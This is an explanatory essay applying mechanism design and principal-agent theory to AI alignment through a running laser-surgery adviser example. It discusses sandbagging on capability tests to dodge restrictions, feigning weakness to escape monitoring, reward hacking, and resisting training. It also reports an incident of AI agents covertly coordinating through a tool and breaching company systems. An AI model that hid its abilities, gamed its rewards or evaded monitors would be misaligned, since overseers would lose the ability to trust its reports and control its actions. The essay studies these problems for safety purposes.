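# Mechanism design for getting useful help from experts who care only about their score

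## The problem of experts who care only about their score

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it. Leonid Hurwicz began it in 1960 and shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. A related field, principal-agent theory, studies what happens when one person delegates a task to another who has different interests. Economists developed both with firms, auctions and insurers in mind. Researchers now also apply them to AI systems, which write and run code, manage inboxes and place trades for people who cannot follow everything the systems do.

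Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written form of a 2019 talk by the research lab's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, describes one version of this problem. It starts with someone who wears glasses and is considering laser eye surgery but doesn't feel able to decide alone. A good answer would account for the risk of complications, the costs over the years, and how much she minds wearing glasses. Doctors know some of this, people who have had the operation know other parts, and machines may one day know it better than anyone. But suppose each adviser cares only about the grade she gives the answer, which might determine a person's payment or serve as the reward signal in training an AI system. The problem is how she can arrange the interaction so that they try to be as helpful as an adviser who cared about her.

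### The basic terms

The *principal* is the person who wants help, here the patient. She assigns a number, the *score*, which the *expert* acts to raise. The expert (economists say "agent") knows more or can do more than she does, and might be a surgeon who wants a fee or a language model in training. The *mechanism* is the rules of the interaction. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Hurwicz defined it as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages.

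Suppose the patient asks two surgeons for a written recommendation and pays $200 to the one she finds more convincing. This is a poor mechanism if confidence sways her, because both surgeons then do best to write confidently whatever they have found. If only one admits doubts, that surgeon loses the money, so writing confidently is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no expert gains by deviating alone. The mechanism is not *incentive-compatible*, which would require honest reporting to be each expert's best strategy when the others are honest too.

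When the expert also acts, the definition expands to include obedience as well as honesty. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) requires the two jointly, because an expert may misreport and then disobey the instruction based on that false report. For example, a surgeon could tell a patient that her eyes need the more expensive procedure and then perform the cheaper one.

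The *first best* is the result she would get if she knew everything the experts know and could direct them. In her case, it is the choice she would make with the surgeons' knowledge and her own preferences. A *hidden action* is effort or conduct she cannot observe, such as whether a surgeon read the recent trials or wrote from memory. Economists also call the problem of hidden actions moral hazard.

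The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), written for the prize to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, gives the standard model. The expert chooses an effort *a*, which costs him *c(a)*. The principal gains *b(a)* + *ε*, where *ε* is luck. First-best effort maximises *b(a)* − *c(a)*. If the principal could see *a*, she could get that effort by paying well for it and badly for any other. But she sees only her own gain, which includes luck, so she has to base the payment on that. If the expert doesn't mind risk and has enough money, he can pay her a fixed fee and keep the whole gain, as a franchisee does, and his own interest then leads him to choose the best effort. The patient can't use this arrangement, because her gain from a good decision is her eyesight and comfort, which she can't transfer to a surgeon.

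### Effort, honesty and relevance

An expert's answer is helpful only if the expert put work into it, truthfully reported what they found, and addressed what the principal wanted to know. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two hold.

An expert can be honest and still put in too little effort. A surgeon may truthfully tell a patient what he remembers about cases like hers without having opened a journal in ten years. Pay affects how hard people work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Lazear's study of a car-glass company where output per worker rose 44% after a switch from fixed pay to pay per piece. About half the rise came from the average worker's response and half from more productive people choosing to work there. It is less obvious that a machine could shirk, but *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that it could, since work costs an AI agent's provider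 money and the agent may come to economise too, by design or through training. Its example is Claude Code, a coding agent whose thinking and effort settings changed so that it used fewer resources on each task. This shows a provider economising rather than a model doing less work to raise its own score, but the user may get the same thin answer either way.

An expert who has worked hard to find the right answer may still lie about it. A surgeon may examine a patient carefully, know that an operation would be a mistake, and recommend it anyway because he earns more by operating. Economists call such services credence goods: the seller knows what the buyer needs, and the buyer may never find out. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes experiments that recreate such markets with language models as experts. The experimenters varied the model's objective and the market's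 rules, which in some versions made the service verifiable or the expert liable. They tested whether a model would stay honest under temptation rather than assuming an answer.

Relevance is easier to overlook, because an irrelevant answer can be true and take a lot of work to produce. Ought's example is a donor who funds cancer research and wants dead ends ruled out quickly. The researchers want that too, but they also want to publish papers and advance their careers, so they may spend years on sound results that don't help answer the donor's question. Similarly, a careful and accurate comparison of ten-year costs is little help to a patient who mainly wants to know about driving at night.

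A score that fixes one of these failures may not fix the others. For example, paying an expert by the hour rewards time spent, and paying for accuracy rewards true statements even if they don't address what the patient asked.

### Closed and open-ended tasks

This problem matters little for some tasks, which Ought calls closed, because the principal can check the result directly. For example, the principal can tell who won a game of Go by counting the territory on the board, and whether somebody persuaded Bob to buy a book by asking whether he paid. In open-ended tasks, such as designing a great board game or finding a book that will help Bob, a large part of the job is working out what success would be. For the book, that includes working out what Bob needs help with and which kinds of help he would value.

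The surgery question is open-ended, and the patient can't reliably judge the advice by its outcome or by the reasoning behind it. Outcomes arrive late, sometimes after many years, and are hard to interpret. If she has the operation and is content, she still doesn't know how content she would have been with glasses. She can't fully check the reasoning because the experts know more than she does, and a good argument and a bad one may look equally plausible to a layperson.

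Economists have studied a version of this problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a researcher hired to develop a new technology, where nobody can specify the invention beforehand and perhaps nobody can verify its quality afterwards. Performance pay is of little use in that case, so Hart proposed allocating decision rights carefully, for instance by settling who will own the invention. This doesn't help the patient, who already has the right to decide but lacks the knowledge to use it.

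People are tempted to replace an open-ended task with a similar one that is easier to measure. Stuhlmüller's example was Facebook's news feed, which maximised the attention people gave it because nobody could measure the value they got from it. In 2019 Ought wrote that machine learning worked only where there was a clean metric or rapid feedback. Companies now also train models on open-ended requests, with people and other AI systems assigning the rewards, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes. The difficulty now is that these graders can reward only what they recognise as good.

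Ought was hopeful because hard questions depend on easier ones. The patient can't judge an answer to "Should I have the surgery?", but she can judge a summary of the ten most relevant Reddit posts by reading the posts. Ought proposed using judgments on easier questions like this to evaluate answers to the hard one, which it called factored evaluation.

### Payment and training reward

The argument so far applies equally to a surgeon and a program. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats the mismatch between an AI system's objectives and ours as what economists, lawyers and political scientists already call a principal-agent problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops the parallel. A contract specifies what a person will earn for each action, and a reward function does the same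 for a learning system. Both have gaps for much the same reasons. Nobody can foresee every circumstance, and spelling out even the foreseeable ones takes a lot of work.

Stuhlmüller therefore set aside the differences between the two kinds of expert and asked what a designer can do by assuming only that experts try to raise a score. Whether AI systems do this has to be tested by experiment. He thought designers would eventually have to assume more, but that this was a good place to start, since a mechanism that needs few assumptions will suit many kinds of expert. Bergemann and colleagues make a similar case with the auctioneer, who raises revenue without knowing how the human brain makes choices. The AI designer is in a somewhat weaker position, because an auctioneer at least knows that bidders want the painting and would rather keep their money.

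The score itself works differently in the two cases. When the score is money, the principal has to pay it. The expert can also turn the offer down, and the principal usually can't impose negative payments; *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) lists both among the standard constraints on a contract. James Mirrlees showed in 1975 that a principal can sometimes get close to the first best by threatening an enormous penalty for results that would be very unlikely if the expert had done as agreed, but these constraints rule out such a threat in ordinary contracts.

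Letting people refuse to take part can also prevent deals that would benefit everyone involved. The Nobel Prize's account of the theory gives the example of a piano sale in which the buyer and seller each know only their own valuation, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. No mechanism that both would join voluntarily leads to a sale every time one would benefit them both. Under the best such mechanism, they trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 0.25.

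*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models a principal who oversees one AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. Training rewards are numbers in a computer, and they matter to her only through their effect on what the two systems do. Bergemann and colleagues therefore assume that she can set rewards of any size without loss to herself, which in theory makes penalties as large as Mirrlees's possible again. However, determining which reward an answer deserves takes substantial resources, so the model counts an unnecessary audit as a loss.

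Training also changes the expert's values, whereas a surgeon who gets a bonus still wants roughly what he wanted before. *How to Count AIs* describes a model as generalising, from its outputs and the rewards they received, a set of values that guide it from then on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that people arrive with goals of their own, while the designer sets an AI system's goal. She would not need to offer the system incentives if the goal she set were the one she wanted. However, she sets it by stating a reward, which may differ from what she wants, so the conflict of interest returns once training is under way.

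Selection can do similar damage without any scheming. If developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, the misbehaviour they don't catch survives, and Bergemann and colleagues point out that the model may end up behaving well only where oversight is strong. A badly chosen training reward can therefore do more harm than a badly chosen bonus, which is merely wasted, because it can also leave the principal with a worse expert for the next task.

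Money can still matter when the expert is a machine, because someone who rents a finished AI system is paying its provider. Not all theorems about paid experts carry over to experts who care only about their score. Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020), concluded that existing economic models are too sensitive to their assumptions to reveal much about AI agents, though models built for the purpose might.

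### The designer's decisions

The principal should first write down what she doesn't know about the experts' goals, abilities and knowledge. Next, she should decide what the score should measure. She needs to do both before choosing a scoring method, and that choice depends mostly on what she can check.

Bergemann and colleagues show how much turns on it when there is a single expert. If the principal can measure exactly both what the expert did and the state of the world, she can price every combination and reach the first best. If she can measure the state but not the action, a score can draw out what the expert believes, though not what he wants or is capable of. If she can measure neither, they call the attempt futile. For advice, the cases look like this:

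| What the patient can check | In the surgery example | How she can score it |
|---|---|---|
| The report | A forecast of how many of a clinic's patients will need a second operation this year | A formula under which the expert's true belief earns the most on average |
| The result of acting on it | Her eyesight after the operation, but not how she would have fared in glasses | A score that depends on how the chosen option turns out |
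| Part of the reasoning | Whether a trial says what the surgeon claims it says | Smaller questions that she can judge, or a contest in which experts attack each other's arguments |
| Nothing | Neither the outcome nor the argument | A comparison of the experts' answers with one another |

The bottom row requires at least two experts so that she can compare one against the other. She must also decide how much each expert's reward should depend on what the others do, since this can make them compete or give them a reason to collude.

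Last, she has to find out whether the experts respond to the score at all. Ought's early experiments had not yet tested this. Ought told one participant to answer honestly and another to trick the person judging the answers, and only the second participant's reward depended on the verdict. When an audience member asked whether the honest expert earned anything for winning, Stuhlmüller said that this was the long-run plan, and that for the moment Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing".

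## Stating what is unknown about the expert

The experts in Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) are "only trying to optimize clear feedback signals". Bergemann and colleagues instead assume an expert that wants a high score but also has preferences of its own. The principal knows neither those preferences nor what the expert can do.

If a surgeon cares only about his score, a patient who can see which operation he performs can get the one she wants by scoring it higher. If he also enjoys performing one of the operations, the difference in scores has to outweigh that preference, and she doesn't know how strong it is. An expert that cares only about its score will deliberately fail a test only if the low mark leads to a higher total score later. An expert with other preferences may also fail deliberately so that it stays free to act on them.

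### What an expert's type contains

Bergemann and colleagues collect everything the principal doesn't know about the expert into its *type*. A surgeon's type would contain:

- the actions he can take, such as the operations he is able to perform;
- his preferences, which give a number to each combination of an action and a state of the world (the state might be whether the patient's cornea is thick enough for laser surgery);
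- his belief about how likely each state is before he examines her;
- his information, meaning how reliably his scan will tell a thick cornea from a thin one.

The expert's possible actions and his information make up his capability, and his preferences are what AI researchers call alignment. The principal doesn't know the expert's type, but she assigns a probability to every possible type and state. She and the expert may disagree about how likely a state is, as long as the expert doesn't rule out anything she considers possible.

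Events then follow in a fixed order:

1. The expert, knowing its type, sends a report about it.
2. The mechanism replies with an instruction, which is a plan for what to do after each signal the expert might receive.
3. The expert privately receives a signal about the state. For the surgeon, this is the result of the scan.
4. The expert acts. It gets its own payoff from the action plus a score, which can depend on the report and on whatever the principal can measure about the action and the state.

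A score of minus infinity stands for a prohibition, so the same model covers training rewards and permissions, such as whether an AI agent may use someone's computer. Bergemann and colleagues count as a report any earlier behaviour to which the principal responds, including test results, a proposed action awaiting approval, an interview, or a record built up during a trial period. A model that deliberately does badly on a test has therefore sent a false report.

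### Hiding ability

Experts can understate their ability by leaving problems unsolved, but they can't solve problems beyond their ability. In the model, one type of expert can imitate another if it can do everything the other can and its information is at least as good. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deliberately did worse after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or removal of the skill. They also cite work showing that models can resist training meant to draw out a skill, by never trying the relevant behaviour.

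Economists call this situation partial verification, because the principal can disprove some lies but not others. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, asked when the *revelation principle* still holds in this situation. Under this principle, whatever the designer can achieve with some mechanism, she can also achieve with one in which the expert reports its type and does best by being honest and obedient, so she doesn't have to search through every possible set of rules. If the expert would have lied under the old rules, the new mechanism can respond to an honest report as the old one would have responded to the lie, which leaves the expert no reason to lie.

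This argument can fail when an expert can tell only some lies. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) reproduces Green and Laffont's example with three types of expert. Suppose they are surgeons. The junior surgeon can pass for mid-level but not senior, the mid-level surgeon can pass for senior, and the senior surgeon can only present himself as senior. All three want to perform a difficult operation, and the patient would accept anyone but the junior. She can get what she wants by reserving the operation for surgeons who present themselves as senior, because the mid-level surgeon will claim to be senior and the junior can't. Honest reports can't produce the same result, because the patient would have to accept a surgeon who presents himself as mid-level, and the junior would then claim to be mid-level too.

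Bergemann and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. This assumption fits certificates that an expert can withhold but can't forge. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggested that Green and Laffont's condition may be too restrictive. A noisy test of AI systems could violate Bergemann and colleagues' assumption if luck sometimes lets a model pass for a slightly better one but never for a much better one. Strausz's remedy is to let the outcome depend on the evidence an expert shows as well as on what he claims. The mid-level surgeon can then honestly say he is mid-level, and the patient can require the senior credentials, which he can show and the junior can't.

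### Lying and then disobeying

A mechanism that deters lying and disobedience separately can still fail to deter a double deviation, in which the expert does both. Suppose a developer monitors AI systems that test as strong and leaves weak ones alone, since a weak system can do little harm. A strong system gets a payoff of 5 if it is honest and obedient. It gets 3 if it pretends to be weak and does the simple work it is then given, and 0 if it is honest but disobeys, because the monitoring catches it. Either deviation alone lowers its payoff, but pretending to be weak and then disobeying raises it to 8, because the developer isn't monitoring it.

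Bergemann and colleagues give an exact test for which behaviour a principal can induce when the score depends on the report and the action but not on the state. Their condition, nested cyclical monotonicity, has an inner part about obedience and an outer part about honesty.

For obedience, suppose the patient wants surgery if the scan shows a thick cornea and glasses if it shows a thin one, but only the surgeon sees the scan. Operating is worth $100 more to the surgeon than prescribing glasses when the cornea is thick, and $300 more when it is thin, because he finds such cases interesting. She must pay him at least $300 extra for glasses to stop him operating on thin corneas, but then he will prescribe glasses for thick corneas too, so no payment gets him to do what she wants in both cases.

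The inner condition identifies such cases without trying out any payments. For any cycle of signals, we add up what the expert would gain, according to his own preferences, by responding to each signal with the action meant for the next one. The scores cancel out because he takes the same actions overall, only in response to different signals. If the total gain is positive, no score can induce the intended behaviour. The surgeon loses $100 on the thick cornea and gains $300 on the thin one, so his total gain is $200 and no score will work.

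To test for honesty, the principal treats each report as a choice of a schedule of scores. She works out how much each type would get from each schedule if it then did whatever suited it best, including disobeying, so the test covers the double deviation. She then adds up the gains around cycles of types in which each type claims to be the next, leaving out claims that a type can't support. If she can find schedules for which no total is positive, she can make honesty the best strategy by adding a suitable fixed amount to the score for each report. A computer can quickly check whether a given pattern of behaviour passes the whole test, but finding the best pattern is harder.

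### An expert that hides its ability

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to *sandbagging*, which means underperforming on purpose. The state *θ* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The principal wants the expert's action *a* to match *θ* and loses (*a* − *θ*)². The expert sees *θ*, but its own loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias, so if left alone it chooses *θ* + *b*. Its ability *c* is the highest action it can take. The principal can't see *θ* and can only cap the action, for example by limiting spending or access to tools. She tests the expert first and sets the cap based on the result.

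If the principal knew the expert's bias, the best cap would be 1 − *b*, which has no effect on an expert that can't reach it. This cap is the midpoint of the range of states where it limits the expert, so within that range the action is too high as often as it is too low. For an expert with a bias of 0.25 and an ability of 1, a cap of 0.75 reduces her expected loss from about 0.052 to 0.042.

She doesn't know the expert's ability, though the example assumes she knows how bias varies with it. The expert can score below its ability but not above it, so it will be honest only if a higher score never brings a tighter cap.

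Suppose more able experts are less biased, with bias *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c* for an expert of ability *c*. An expert with an ability of 0.9 has a bias of 0.14 and should get a cap of 0.86, while one with an ability of 1 has a bias of 0.1 and should get a cap of 0.9. The less able expert would like the looser cap but can't reach the score required for it, and the more able expert has no reason to understate their ability. The principal therefore does as well as if she knew every expert's type. She still falls short of the first best because she can't see the state and the experts are still biased.

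If abler experts are more biased, the test stops being useful. With *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1, an expert with an ability of 0.8 should get a cap of 0.78, and one with an ability of 1 should get only 0.7. The abler expert would therefore score 0.8 on purpose to get the higher cap. Caps that fall with ability don't work for this reason, and caps that rise with it would give the most freedom to the most biased experts. The best remaining policy is a single cap for everyone, equal to 1 minus the root-mean-square bias of the experts able to exceed it. If abilities are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, the cap is about 0.75.

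Bias may also rise with ability up to a point and then fall. In that case, experts of middling ability get the same cap, and the most able get a looser one because their scores prove that they belong to the less biased group.

This matters for the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under which a model's release depends on its tested capabilities. A developer who thinks more capable models are more dangerous will want tighter restrictions on models that score higher, and a strategic model can avoid those restrictions by underperforming. This works only if the model can underperform without being detected. Bergemann and colleagues mention that adding a small amount of noise to a model may help to reveal hidden abilities, which would rule out some kinds of sandbagging.

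The principal could also study the expert's bias directly, for instance by examining a model's internal workings. In another of their examples, every expert can take any action and only the bias is unknown. As long as no possible bias is too large, the best rule is again a single cap, equal to 1 − √(*m*² + *s*²), where *m* is the average bias she expects and *s* is the standard deviation. If she thinks biases of 0.1 and 0.3 are equally likely, she should set the cap at about 0.78, just as she would for a known bias of about 0.22.

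Reducing the expert's average bias and learning more about its actual bias have similar effects on the cap, but each makes the other more valuable. A less biased expert gets more freedom, so knowing how it will use that freedom matters more. When the average bias is high, however, more uncertainty can reduce the expected loss, because a wider spread makes a nearly unbiased expert more likely and the cap limits the harm from a very biased one. In a case with an average bias of 0.31, uncertainty starts to reduce the loss once the standard deviation passes about 0.22.

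### How much the principal must still know

The principal can use this theory without knowing the expert's type, but she must know the possible actions and types, the probability of each type, and which types can pass for which others. In the sandbagging example, she must also know how bias varies with ability, because the value of testing depends on whether bias rises or falls as ability increases. Bergemann and colleagues analyze both cases but don't say which applies to AI systems.

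In Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*, Lynne Kiesling, who works on electricity markets, objects that the designer's beliefs are fixed at the start and nobody can revise the rules. She prefers systems that correct themselves. Her example is a market in which thermostats and water heaters bid for electricity every few minutes, so the price rises whenever their demand is too high. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, those on real-time prices reduced their peak demand by 15 to 17%. This worked because a meter measures exactly how much electricity a household uses. A patient can't measure the quality of advice that way, so she may not find out that a correction is needed.

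Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, answers part of the objection by extending the framework to long-term relationships. He distinguishes what an expert can do from what the principal permits it to do, so the principal can reward good behaviour now with the prospect of wider permissions later. In a simple version, the losses caused by the expert's initial private information shrink steadily over time, which is a reason to grant autonomy in stages. Losses from hidden actions need not shrink. The principal can respond to the expert's record, but she must still decide in advance how to respond to every possible record.

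Actions that nobody has foreseen are a harder problem. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda for economists, the UK AI Security Institute, which helped fund the work of Bergemann and colleagues, asks how well safety mechanisms would survive if an AI system could do things its designers hadn't anticipated. Existing results on unknown actions, such as those favouring linear contracts, assume that no action can severely harm the principal. The institute also asks what strategic AI systems will choose to reveal, how to model experts with limited reasoning ability, and how to prevent collusion between an AI system and its monitors.

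Training changes an AI system's values, so a system that knows it is in training may act to avoid being changed. This problem is on the agenda, but the framework and most of economics leave it out. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, a report affects only the instruction and the score, and the expert's preferences stay the same. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, their wider project also covers memory, because developers can build AI systems that forget.

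The theory assumes that the principal keeps her word, since an expert reveals its ability only if it trusts her to set the cap she announced. When abler experts are less biased, she has no reason to break this promise, because she would choose the same caps after learning their abilities. When bias first rises with ability and then falls, she would want to tighten the cap for some experts of middling ability once their scores had identified them, and experts who foresaw this would hide their ability. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) finds that if the principal can't commit herself, testing helps only when the AI system has imperfect recall, for example when it can't remember whether it has already taken the test.

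The theory adds the score to the expert's own payoff as if both were measured in the same units, and it allows unlimited scores, so a large enough score can outweigh any preference. This assumes that the value the expert places on the score can grow without limit. A surgeon who would not harm a patient for any sum of money doesn't fit this assumption, and neither would an AI system that cared about some goal more than about any reward. The assumption matters most in a result on scoring experts against one another, where it helps to make almost any behaviour achievable.

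The sandbagging example uses only caps, so it needs no large rewards, but it works only if the expert can't get around the caps. Kiesling describes an incident in which AI agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden communication channel, coordinated over about three months, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Even a strict list of permitted tools may fail if one of them has a use that nobody thought of.

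### Whether AI systems have preferences

Bergemann and colleagues offer several ways to understand the claim that an AI system has preferences. Taken literally, its preferences are whatever training has reinforced, although the stages of training are complicated enough that developers may not know what those preferences are. Preferences can also serve as a standard for advanced systems. Bergemann and colleagues expect systems that compete in markets to become coherent, because a competitor can exploit an incoherent system by offering it a series of trades that each look good to it but together lose it money.

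They answer doubts that a language model wants anything by saying that "preferences" may only summarise coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable and consistent, an economist can describe them as if the system were maximising something, whatever is going on inside it. They cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, in which GPT's budget allocations often passed economists' tests of consistency. In a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models were more likely to have transitive preferences, meaning that if they chose A over B and B over C, they also chose A over C. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is more cautious. Developers build AI systems to optimise, which makes economic models a natural fit, but their methods can also cause behaviour that those economic models don't predict.

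The reply is reasonable, but a summary of past choices helps the principal only if it also describes later ones. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences researchers measure can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. This is a problem for the sandbagging example, because a model may receive very different prompts in testing and in use. If its preferences change with the prompt, an honest test result may be a poor guide to its behavior after release.

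## Choosing what the score measures

A patient can check a surgeon's account of an operation's risks against published trials. If she scores surgeons only on the accuracy of that account, a surgeon with limited time will spend it getting the figures right instead of finding out how she lives.

### Rewarding part of the work

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) gave this problem its standard form in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They opened with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed salary, expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the test. In earlier models, performance pay motivated people to work but exposed them to risk. When a job has several parts, it also affects how people divide their attention among them.

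Suppose a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and without some attention to detail the job is worthless to her. How hard the builder finds the job depends only on his total effort. Even a small bonus for finishing on time leads him to put all his effort into speed, because an hour spent on detail earns him nothing. With a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he does as she asks. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

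This result depends on the builder doing some work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working, up to a point. An expert that cares only about its score has no such motive, and a constant score gives it no reason to prefer good work to bad.

The conclusion also depends on whether one part of the job makes another easier. Rewarding test results becomes more attractive if teaching basic skills helps a teacher to teach reasoning, and less attractive if the two compete for the same hours. Prendergast (1999) reviews research on incentives in firms and cites studies in which people moved their effort towards whatever their pay rewarded.

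A measure that normally rises and falls with what the principal wants can also mislead. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying for something other than the principal's own objective generally fails to reach the first best, even when the expert doesn't mind risk. How badly it fails depends on whether the actions that raise the measure also raise value to the principal. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a garage, completed repairs may be a good measure while mechanics repair only what is broken, but once the garage pays per repair, mechanics can earn more by selling customers repairs they don't need.

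### A worked example

Suppose the value of a surgeon's report to a patient is its accuracy plus its relevance. Each equals the square root of the effort he puts into it, so additional effort helps less and less, and his total effort is 1. An even split gives the patient √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, which is the highest possible value (the first best).

If the score measures only accuracy, a surgeon who puts weight *λ* on the score and 1 − *λ* on the patient's aims maximises accuracy + (1 − *λ*) × relevance. He does best by dividing his effort between accuracy and relevance in the ratio 1 to (1 − *λ*)².

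| Weight on the score (*λ*) | Effort on accuracy | Effort on relevance | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The patient loses less than 1% of the first best when the surgeon puts a weight of 0.2 on the score, and 29% when the surgeon cares only about the score.

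### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The patient could try to write a more complete score, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider gaps in a reward largely unavoidable. Some circumstances are unforeseen, and designers leave out things that nobody knows how to train a system on, much as contracts leave out things that no court could verify. A designer may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to revise the reward when she knows more.

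People manage with incomplete contracts because other rules fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Adding "don't break vases" to its reward would also fail if the boxes held medical equipment somebody urgently needed.

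Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will therefore need to consult the laws and customs around a task, as the worker does. Language models now know a lot about these customs, but an expert that cares only about its score will follow them only if doing so affects the score. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2018 work mostly conceptual and turns the comparison into an optimisation problem, in which a principal chooses a reward based on how the model will respond.

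### Reward hacking

AI researchers call exploiting such gaps reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a score is hackable if one way of behaving gets a higher score than another but has a lower true value. The surgeon's score is hackable because putting all his effort into accuracy raises it from 0.71 to 1.00 while lowering the value of his report from 1.41 to 1.00. The definition doesn't require any intention to cheat.

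The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for several kinds of behaviour. A system may exploit errors in a reward model, which is a model trained to predict people's ratings. It may pass the visible tests without solving the problem, or tamper with the environment in which the tests run. It may also neglect qualities that nobody measures, as in the multitask model. In a well-known case, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it went in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

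Training on rewards can make such behaviour more common. *EvalSafetyGap* reports a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive because the rates depend on the tasks.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a distortion much like the surgeon's. Models rewarded for avoiding false statements learned to put less information in their answers. The paper then used rewards that balanced accuracy against the quality of the response. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) deals with questions that have no answer. A model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know, so the paper added unanswerable problems to the training. On those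 problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other reply earned 0.

### Whether distortion is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that any AI system optimised against a limited evaluation will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. They start from four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

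- the quality of work has at least two dimensions;
- the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does;
- the system responds to the evaluation;
- its resources are limited.

They then add a model of behaviour that generalises the surgeon's case. Quality *i* is worth *wᵢ* to the principal and has weight *rᵢ* in the score. The system acts as if its weight were *λrᵢ* + (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ* when the evaluation covers it and (1 − *λ*)*wᵢ* when it doesn't, with *λ* between 0 and 1. Dividing this weight by *wᵢ* gives the *distortion index*. For the surgeon with *λ* = 0.8, the index is 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for relevance. Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index, and Wang and Huang prove that they never get more effort than in the first best and usually get less.

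A designer could compute the index before releasing a system. Reward models are programs, so she can calculate how much each quality changes the score. She would estimate *wᵢ* by asking experts or users, and *λ* by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a pleasing one, for example, the reward model will give too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index will predict flattery.

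Because total effort is fixed, the designer has to compare the indices with one another. Wang and Huang are wrong that a measured quality gets more effort than in the first best only if its index exceeds 1. The surgeon's index for accuracy is exactly 1, yet he gives accuracy 0.96 of his effort instead of the first-best 0.5.

Wang and Huang leave experiments on the index to future work. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, includes a version of the index based on how well a set of tests covers each quality. Nadaf also found that, in two widely used reward models, a component's apparent contribution to the score did not predict how far the score moved when Nadaf replaced that component's activity. This is a reason for caution about interpreting a reward model from its internals.

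The proof that unmeasured qualities lose effort is sound, but "inevitable" comes from the model of behaviour, not from the four assumptions. In the model, the score has some influence on effort and unmeasured qualities don't count towards the score, so effort has to shift away from them. The four assumptions also allow a score equal to accuracy plus relevance, which meets the second assumption because it is one number for two qualities. A surgeon who cared only about this score would split his effort evenly between the two and reach a score of 1.41.

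Wang and Huang reply that a single grade controls only one direction of improvement. But in their model the principal's aims also add up to a single number, so one direction is enough if it is the right one. The hard part is finding a grader who knows how much the principal values everything. In open-ended tasks there may be no such grader, so distortion is likely, though the model doesn't prove that it must occur.

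Their next argument concerns AI agents that use tools. Each tool adds one quality to check, whether the agent uses it correctly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who checks five qualities per tool covers 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. Coverage therefore falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of their number. This follows if a fixed share of pairs interact and each quality costs at least some minimum amount to check, but not if each new tool interacts with only a few others.

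The result that Wang and Huang cite doesn't support their conclusion that distortion must grow as coverage falls. Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities and the expert still puts a weight of 0.8 on the score. The principal loses about 17% of the first best when the score covers half the qualities and about 25% when it covers a sixth, but only 7% when it covers 1%, because few measured qualities remain to draw effort away from the others. The conclusion does hold for an expert that cares only about its score. At 1% coverage, such an expert delivers a tenth of the first best.

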